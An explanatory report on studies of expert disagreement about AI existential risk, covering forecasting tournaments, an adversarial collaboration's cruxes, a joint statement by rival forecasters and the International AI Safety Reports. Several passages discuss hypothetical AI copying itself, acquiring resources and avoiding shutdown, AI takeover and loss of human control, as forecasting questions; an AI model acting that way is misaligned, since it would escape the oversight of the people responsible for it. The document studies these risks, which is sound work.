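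Another possible reason is that people had committed themselves in public. After the first stage, participants could see one another's forecasts and did not have to be anonymous. The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, had the AI model Claude compare the 2023 working paper with the journal article. The unverified result, *Deep Analysis*, quotes the article as saying that the decision on anonymity "may have been a mistake", because people find it easier to change their minds in private. The article proposes encouraging or requiring anonymous judgments in all four stages next time.

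Anonymity would probably increase convergence, judging by the Delphi experiments, though some of that convergence might be conformity. It's unclear how exposed participants felt. One remembered their teammates as about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wondered whether the strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness", which could happen even if nobody used a real name.

### Did the participants know the arguments?

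Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, described trying to persuade the sceptics. Many suspected that recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and McCluskey couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. McCluskey mainly succeeded with one person, who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed this person to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and they began to see the problem as solvable. McCluskey also doubted that either group had much new knowledge of the subject, and thought that many of the changes in forecasts might be "the blind leading the blind".

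Other participants were harsher. One recalled a teammate who said that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another had seen people give an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, even though anything that happens by 2030 also happens by 2050. The same participant had seen someone predict that fewer than 100 people would live in the future. A few thought the organisers had been too generous about who counted as a superforecaster. These complaints come from people who chose to comment online, so they may not be typical.

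Karger read the discussions as they happened and agreed that their quality varied. Some were excellent, and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". But Karger saw good and bad engagement in every group, and pointed out that critics can always say people should have thought harder. The institute's 2023 follow-up tested that objection by focusing only on AI, and its participants also converged very little.

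### Too many questions and too little time

McCluskey counted 59 questions and thought the discussion was spread too thinly across them. The organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Karger agreed that the organisers should have asked fewer questions, and regretted that nobody had guided the arguments or arranged calls between people who disagreed.

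The time was also poorly distributed. By McCluskey's account, the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, but discussion was mostly unproductive after the first couple of weeks. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for most of the feedback and by then had forgotten their reasoning. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, effort had faded and posting was no longer required. If that was common, participants put the least effort into the stage best designed to bring the two sides together.

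About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 10% to 20% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the announcement gave the dropout rates as 51% and 19%. *Deep Analysis* quotes a footnote from the journal article saying that 39 experts and 72 superforecasters finished all four stages, which implies dropout rates of 56% and 10%.

Dropouts can distort the measured movement in either direction. If their early forecasts stay in the final median, many of the answers can't change, which hides some of the movement among the people who stayed. Removing their forecasts can shift the median even if nobody changes a forecast. Suppose nine experts start at 1%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%, a median of 6%. If one of the experts at 3% and those at 6%, 15% and 20% drop out, the median of the remaining five is 3%, a fall as large as the one among the tournament's AI experts.

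Karger accepted that dropout was a big problem for measuring changes in belief but thought it had little effect on the final forecasts, because the people who left probably wouldn't have changed their forecasts much. That is plausible, since those who stayed didn't change theirs much either, but nobody knows what those who left would have done after months of argument.

### Experts who were already worried

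About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement devotes much of its attention to extinction risks. The organisers had contacted laboratories, companies and think tanks, asked their professional networks to spread the word, and advertised on the movement's online forum. More than 500 people applied, and analysts judged their expertise from their publications and work history. Karger called the result a convenience sample and didn't claim it represented AI experts in general.

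Karger also argued that selection could have had the opposite effect. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are. But three refusals can't have changed much in a group of 80. The overlap with effective altruism is much larger and could well have raised the experts' starting estimates.

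A panel with fewer members of that movement might therefore have started closer to the superforecasters. But selecting people who were already concerned explains the initial gap better than it explains why the gap lasted. It helps explain why the gap lasted only if people who have built a career or a social life around a danger are also harder to persuade that it is small, which the tournament didn't test.

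### Unstable numbers

The Unjournal published two evaluations of the working paper in the summer of 2024, beginning with *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluators criticised the lack of training for participants and the statistical methods. They also asked whether participants had anchored on earlier forecasts, which the organisers displayed with the questions. Four of the seven estimates listed for AI risk were 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%, but this doesn't prove that they copied the list, since many already had views and may have influenced the published estimates. The authors gave no written reply to the evaluations.

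An experiment with members of the public showed that estimates of such small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance of AI extinction by 2100, between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. The organisers then asked them again, this time requesting odds and giving examples of rare events such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the organisers removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list.

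Experts and superforecasters are more used to probabilities, and an institute employee expected the effect to be weaker among them, but nobody had tested that when Karger gave the interview. Even a small fraction of the effect would be larger than the change in forecasts during the tournament. So the difference between 3% and 0.38% might partly reflect how the two groups use small numbers, and the experts may have dropped from 6% to 3% partly because they had more practice with such numbers.

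### No comparison group

Everyone who stayed in the tournament took part in the discussions, and Karger acknowledged that the experts might have become less worried because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time. Answering the same questions again can also bring people closer together, as it did for the control group in RAND's 1964 Delphi experiment. The narrowing of the gap between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.05) only if the forecasts are treated as independent. They were not independent, because participants had read and debated one another's forecasts for months, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

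The organisers could have randomly chosen half of the participants to forecast alone in June and again in October. But if only about 40 of the 89 experts had stayed to the end, each half would have had about 20, spread across AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other subjects. The median for AI experts would have depended on a handful of people.

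## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk since 2023

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman introduced the term "adversarial collaboration", according to the forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*. Each side usually has to describe the other's position fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. Psychologists can then run an experiment together. Nobody can run an experiment to test whether AI will destroy humanity by 2100, so participants in collaborations on AI risk look for events in the next few years that would change people's minds.

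### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its collaboration in April and May 2023, partly to test the complaint that participants in its 2022 tournament had never properly engaged with one another. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that all 11 sceptics came from that tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organisers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others.

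The organisers wanted the other group, called "concerned" in the study, to consist of people likely to put the risk above 10%. They began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Because the organisers picked people for their disagreement, the size of the initial gap is weak evidence about experts in general, and the movement during the study is more informative.

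The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covered human extinction and any collapse that kept either the population below 1 million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over the eight weeks and the median concerned participant spent 31, partly because the sceptics had extra work. They had essays to read on why this might be humanity's most important century, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind and Open Philanthropy. The project therefore put more effort into teaching sceptics the case for concern than into teaching concerned participants the case for scepticism. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which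 the two had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened on the forum when exchanges became combative.

### How far they moved

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Gap in points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Gap in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |

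The gap fell by about 20% when measured in percentage points but only about 8% when measured in log-odds. The log-odds gap fell by 0.47, almost exactly as much as the gap over AI extinction fell in the 2022 tournament, though this time the participants focused on AI and had moderators and regular calls.

Nearly all of the narrowing in percentage points came from the concerned group. The sceptics contributed almost two-fifths of the narrowing in log-odds, because their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which increased the odds by a fifth. This rise probably means very little, since five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' mean also fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

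Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody in it raised theirs. Three of the six credited the political response to AI, which had grown quickly after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more achievable. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI "takeover", which is closer to reclassifying the danger than to doubting it, and the sixth gave no reason. By the participants' own accounts, the discussions may have caused only one or two of these changes. The study had no comparison group to show what they would have forecast in June without taking part.

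The sides also disagreed about less extreme disasters, so their dispute isn't just about whether a few people in remote places would survive. The median concerned participant gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median sceptic gave 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe. The gap is smaller in log-odds, at 3.8, but larger in percentage points, at 31.

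### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues organise their findings around four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first is that participants had not engaged enough or did not understand the other side. At the end of the project, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those its opponents gave for that view.

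The lists mostly matched. Concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone was hard, and that the case for concern rested mainly on theory. The sceptics knew that the concerned participants thought AI was progressing faster than expected, that companies had incentives to be careless, and that alignment, or getting AI systems to act as people intend, was a difficult technical problem. Seven of the 11 sceptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group.

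But the main points of the concerned group's summary left out one of the sceptics' main arguments, that 2100 is too soon even if dangerous AI arrives eventually. One concerned participant did single out the related point that adopting AI takes time. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. Some participants also complained that their opponents misunderstood them.

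The organisers judged the match themselves. In a harder test, sceptics would write the case for concern, and concerned readers would try to tell it from one written by someone who shares their view. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first explanation "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems right. Still, the final forecasts differed by a factor of more than 160, and one or two missing arguments seem unlikely to account for much of that.

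### The value of a crux

The second explanation is that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers listed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 37 of them into forecasting questions, 33 meant to take ten minutes each and four meant to take about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then used the participants' answers to calculate how likely a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen.

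To rank the cruxes, the organisers calculated each one's value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the catastrophe from finding out the answer. It uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If you move from a forecast of p to a forecast of q, and q is right, your expected improvement in score is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

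If c is the probability of the crux, p is your present forecast of catastrophe, and p₁ and p₀ are your forecasts if the crux does or doesn't happen, then

value of information = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and gives a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, this person's forecast rises to 28%. If not, it falls to 15.7%. Using base-10 logarithms, the value of learning whether it does is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027, or about 0.0045. Learning whether the catastrophe itself would happen would be worth 0.217. This crux is worth about 2% as much, which would have put it near the top of the concerned group's list.

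That group's best crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. For the median member, it scored 2.4% of the maximum. The group's second-best crux was whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics' best crux, which scored 1.2%, was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would come to put the risk at 5% or more. Their second-best was whether a panel of superforecasters would expect a technology capable of causing human extinction to exist by 2100.

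Six questions were worth nothing to the median person in either group. They included whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment, both of which people often raise in arguments about AI. The data notes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* give the case of a sceptic, Eve, who put the risk at 3% and saw a 15% chance of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks. Eve would have stayed at 3% if the attacks happened, so the question had no value for Eve. (The names in the study are aliases.)

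The sceptics' low starting estimates limited how much any crux could be expected to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. The cruxes seem more informative when only each person's best one is counted, with medians of 5.3% of the maximum for the concerned group and 9.5% for the sceptics. These figures are probably too high, because anyone who makes dozens of hurried guesses will give a few large answers by chance.

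### Convergent cruxes

A crux can inform one person without bringing two people closer together. The organisers therefore measured convergence with the value of discrimination, which is the expected fall in the distance between two people's forecasts once they know the answer to the crux. The distance is the sum of what each person would gain in logarithmic score by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. It equals the difference between their probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds. A crux has to reduce this distance, on average, to count as convergent.

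One of the best questions was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group, the pair with the median result on this question.

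| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 5.00 | 1.13 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 5.29 | 1.60 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 4.81 | 0.92 |
| Expected | | | 21.7 | 4.92 | 1.07 |

Blake gave the crux a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The organisers averaged the two outcomes using a probability of 22.17%, which comes from the geometric mean of their odds. On that average, the distance falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink from 22.7 points to an expected 21.48, a figure they seem to have reached by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Averaging the two gaps directly in points gives about 21.7. By either calculation, one of the best questions in the study would remove about one point of a 23-point disagreement.

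If METR found the abilities, Blake and Yael would both become more worried, but the gap between them would widen because Yael's view would change much more. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely case, in which METR doesn't find the abilities and Yael becomes slightly less worried.

There is a simple reason why good convergent cruxes are hard to find. Suppose both people give the crux the same probability, c. Let a be the worried person's present forecast, with a₁ and a₀ the forecasts if the crux does or doesn't happen, and let b, b₁ and b₀ be the sceptic's. If each person's forecasts are consistent, the two possible forecasts average out to the present one:

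a = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀

b = c × b₁ + (1 − c) × b₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀)

The expected gap between the two forecasts, in percentage points, can't shrink. It equals the present gap if the worried person would stay the more worried of the two whatever the answer. For example, suppose both people give a crux 50%. One answer would move their forecasts from 20% and 2% to 30% and 3%, and the other would move them to 10% and 1%. The gap is 18 points now and would become either 27 or 9, which average 18. If an answer reversed their order, the expected gap would grow, because a gap counts as positive whoever has the higher forecast.

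Any expected narrowing in percentage points must therefore come from disagreement about how likely the crux is. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9, because Blake expects Yael to be wrong about 2030 and to become less worried as a result.

An ideal crux is a question whose implications people agree on but whose likely answer they dispute. In a hypothetical example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI brought explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. The first person gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would bring them close to agreement. No crux in the study came close to this for the typical pair. Counting its ten-minute and hour-long versions together, the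 METR question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. Answering it would remove 23% of the disagreement for one pair but increase the disagreement for a few others. Some concerned participants said they would be reassured if evaluators discovered such a danger, because it would have been caught in time.

### Divergent cruxes

The question about the five alignment researchers was very useful to the concerned group, but it was also the one most likely to push the two sides further apart. The median pair was Riley, who put the risk at 30%, and Claire, who put it at 0.0000001%. Riley would go down to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates and up to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire wouldn't move either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the gap between Riley and Claire would widen from 30 percentage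 points to an expected 33. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their own estimates if the researchers changed theirs.

The two groups also disagreed about the chance of explosive growth, which the organisers defined as an annual rise of more than 15% in world output, by the later deadline of 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every concerned participant gave a higher figure than every sceptic. If such growth happened, ten participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. Those who would be less worried reasoned that people must have found a way to control very powerful AI in order to profit from it.

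### Whether the answers can be trusted

All of these calculations depend on people knowing how they would react to events that haven't happened, and there is reason to doubt that they do. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating AI disasters before 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said such disasters would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting forecast. Individual answers to the longer version included 6% and 90%.

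Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but during the same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because of the political response to AI. If people misjudge their own reactions this badly, a crux that scored low in the study might still matter.

Even a major advance could score low. One question was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving a famous mathematical problem (the Collatz conjecture, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems). The median probability was 20% among the sceptics and 10% in the concerned group. Going by their answers in 2023, such a solution would barely affect the dispute, leaving the median sceptic at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%. For the median pair, the question was a slightly divergent crux.

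The METR question has a deadline of 31 December 2030 and may be hard to judge. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that one reading of the shutdown condition set a much higher bar than the other two conditions, because a model that needs specialised hardware would have to do work that normally takes a team of engineers.

### A thousand years of risk

The evidence is stronger for Rosenberg and colleagues' third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the more distant future. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including human extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median forecast that AI would cause at least one of these.

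| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. Over the whole period, the concerned group estimated a 40% chance of a bad outcome and the sceptics 30%, a gap of only 0.4 in log-odds. The groups also gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

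The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use powerful AI widely. They put the probability of this last outcome at 20%, while the concerned group put it at 4%. The median forecast that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among sceptics.

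The thousand-year forecasts were closer together because the organisers asked a broader question and different beliefs added up to similar totals. Nobody changed their mind between the two questions, so the original disagreement did not narrow. Someone who fears widespread misery in 2700 doesn't agree with someone who expects extinction by 2060, and the two would probably want governments to do different things this decade. But the result is evidence against describing the sceptics as people who think AI is safe. One of them wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity.

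### Different ways of reasoning

The fourth explanation is that the participants disagreed about which kinds of argument to trust, not just about AI. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theory and gave more weight to precedent. The concerned participants thought precedents were a poor guide to something so new. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humanity, while the concerned participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter than itself.

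Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics multiplied the chances of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the chances of all the things that must go right for it to survive. This choice can matter more than any individual estimate, and two people who agree on every step could still end up on opposite sides of the study. Suppose four independent steps each have a 30% chance of going wrong. If extinction requires all four to go wrong, the risk is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

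The groups also trusted different people. News that superforecasters had become worried was worth 1.2% of the maximum to the median sceptic and 0.4% to the median concerned participant. News that alignment researchers had become less worried was worth 2.4% to the concerned group and nothing to the median sceptic. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they respected had changed their minds, there must be good new evidence, and weren't simply planning to follow their friends.

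Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether any of this amounted to a difference in worldview. One pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another thought the pattern followed from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to offer a theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. The study can't settle this because its questions were only about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people reason the same way in other debates.

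*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the study, appeared in *Risk Analysis*. Its subtitle mentions only the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, while the first report's subtitle mentioned its "potential and pitfalls".

### Common ground between two rival forecasts

Two widely read essays from April 2025 set out opposing views of how AI would develop. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon transforms the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argued that AI would spread gradually, as electricity and the internet had. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter of the same name why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views, or to understand one worldview while committed to another.

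On 12 November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), on the blog of the magazine Asterisk. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen took part for *AI 2027*. The statement grew out of a two-day workshop that CSET held in July. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent the workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they all accepted it.

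The statement lists 11 points of agreement, several of them about policy. Both sides want outside audits of AI developers, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they oppose giving current AI systems control over critical infrastructure. They also agree that alignment is unsolved and that a secret burst of rapid AI improvement would be dangerous.

The agreement about forecasts is weaker than it appears. In the first two points, the authors agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can but faster and more cheaply, and that it won't be normal if strong AGI arrives soon. Someone who expects strong AGI in 2030 and someone who doesn't expect it for generations can both accept those points. The authors also say it is "possible" that AI will match the best humans on most existing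 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which commits them to almost nothing.

All the authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently. These forecasts could still be wrong, even though the two opposing camps agree on them.

The statement records some change in belief. When *AI 2027* came out, the median dates for strong AGI given by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. All three had moved towards the other side, but they attributed this to events and improvements in their forecasting model, not to the discussions. Kapoor and Narayanan still expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

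The authors also nearly named a crux. Kapoor and Narayanan had acknowledged earlier that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. The authors said they were still working together on measures that could show which future was approaching.

Since then the argument has moved on to how to interpret the results so far, which can divide even people who agreed about the near future. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the *AI 2027* team later reported that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. The blog gave more weight to the team's estimate that AI was speeding up its own development by only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. A critic of the post objected to its examples of businesses struggling to use AI, arguing that AI companies' rapidly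 growing revenue was better evidence of how fast AI was spreading.

### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject may change their views much more readily than the participants in these projects. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and is one of the five alignment researchers in the 2023 crux, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counter-arguments collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. Audience questions followed.

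Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average shifts below use the midpoint of each range.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average shift in points |
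|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. The talk therefore opened a gap between newcomers and experts, who had started with similar estimates. People also became more confident on average, especially newcomers. This counts as hardening under the definition used for formal assessments, even though most people's estimates hardly changed.

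The result for experts comes from only two people, and their average shift is what you would get if each had moved down by one range. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counter-arguments, but two people are too few to show that. The rise among newcomers is more convincing, but the study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and one of the researchers was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring. The survey also asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so people who had just heard a surprising argument might have remembered knowing less about the subject than they did, which would make newcomers look easier to persuade.

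A simpler explanation for the pattern is that an argument has most of its effect the first time a person hears it. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration had spent months of the previous year in a tournament that covered AI risk, so much of what they heard in their 80 hours was probably familiar. If so, a panel of newcomers would appear much more open to persuasion than a panel of experts, even if both were equally willing to change their minds.

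## International reports on AI safety, 2024 to 2026

The International AI Safety Report has more than 100 contributors and the support of about 30 governments, whereas the 22 participants in the 2023 collaboration spoke only for themselves. Countries at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, agreed to back the report. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired all three.

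### How the report is made

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). A team of just over 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and then three groups read a consolidated draft: an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decided which comments to accept. Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

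Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line, but they do not do this for the AI safety reports. The AI reports can therefore appear much sooner, and no delegation can delay a sentence about losing control of AI. Seventy-five experts produced the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), about six months after the summit. However, a government that supports a report commits itself to very little. China and the United Kingdom both nominated panel members for the 2026 edition, but neither had to accept any of its findings.

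The panel listed in the first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) includes officials from the EU's AI Office and the US Department of Commerce alongside university researchers. When an official raises no objection, that may reflect a scientific opinion, a government's position or neither.

### The same disputes in three editions

The table shows how the writers of each edition described three long-running disputes, with biological weapons added for comparison.

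| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Experts "disagree about how plausible" it is | Opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly" | Views still vary widely |
| Pace of progress | Some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" | "anything from slow to extremely rapid" | Could slow, continue or "accelerate dramatically" |
| Jobs | New work could offset losses, "possibly completely" | "partly or potentially even completely" | Economists disagree about the size of the effect |
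| Biological weapons | "no strong evidence" that current AI poses this risk | One company raised its risk rating from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards after tests could not rule out the danger |

The 2024 and 2025 reports described a broad consensus that existing AI lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. The 2025 report was more precise about the disagreement over future AI, describing three camps: experts who thought loss of control within the next several years was implausible, those who thought it likely, and those who saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more useful than the 2024 wording, but it doesn't show how many experts belonged to each camp or what "modest" meant. Inside Privacy noted that opinion still varied widely a year later.

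The definition of loss of control also changed. In 2024, it meant that society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they were clearly causing harm. In 2025, it meant that AI systems had come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. If a dictator used obedient AI to become impossible to remove, that could count under the first definition because society could no longer constrain the system, but it wouldn't count under the second because the dictator would still be in control. An expert who feared that outcome most could give a lower probability in 2025 without becoming any less worried. The same problem arose in the 2022 Delphi study of COVID-19, whose organisers rewrote statements between rounds.

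The reports gradually moved from describing disagreement about the pace of AI progress to describing uncertainty about it. In the 2024 edition, some experts expected a slowdown, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI began to speed up AI research. Someone almost certain of a plateau and someone almost certain of an acceleration could both accept that statement, and it would also describe the view of one person who had no idea what would happen. Unlike the 2024 wording, it does not show readers that experts disagree.

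The reports became more specific about why experts disagreed. The 2024 report described a disagreement over whether developers could achieve rapid progress by scaling, which means using more computing power and data, or would need new breakthroughs. The 2025 report added "inference scaling", in which a trained model uses more computing power on each problem. For the 2026 edition, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute supplied scenarios and forecasts. Bengio and colleagues added that current trends were consistent with continued improvement, which is slightly firmer than "anything from slow to extremely rapid". However, forecasts commissioned from outside do not show what the report's own contributors expect.

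The reports became slightly less reassuring about jobs between 2024 and 2025. In both editions, many economists expected new jobs and growing demand elsewhere to offset the losses. The 2024 report said the offset might be complete, while the 2025 report said it might be partial, and complete only "potentially". The 2026 report described an open disagreement, with some economists expecting new jobs to make up for the losses and others expecting lower employment and wages. By then, some data showed no effect on total employment but signs of weaker demand for people starting out in a few exposed occupations, such as writing. Both groups of economists can accept those figures, since the first can point to total employment and the second can see the weaker demand as the start of a larger decline.

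The reports' text on biological weapons changed most. The 2024 report found no clear evidence that AI made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did. By January 2025, an AI system had sometimes done better than experts with internet access at planning how to produce such weapons. During 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. That is weaker evidence than a finding that the models would help, but both sides could examine the tests. Nobody can run a comparable test of whether humanity will lose control of AI in the 2030s, and the reports' wording on that question changed much less.

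### One recorded dissenter

The interim edition ends with a page headed "Differing views". The chair and secretariat had tried to reach consensus within the advisory panel and sent its members a near-final draft. Members who still disagreed could have their views printed, and of the 32 panel members, only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so.

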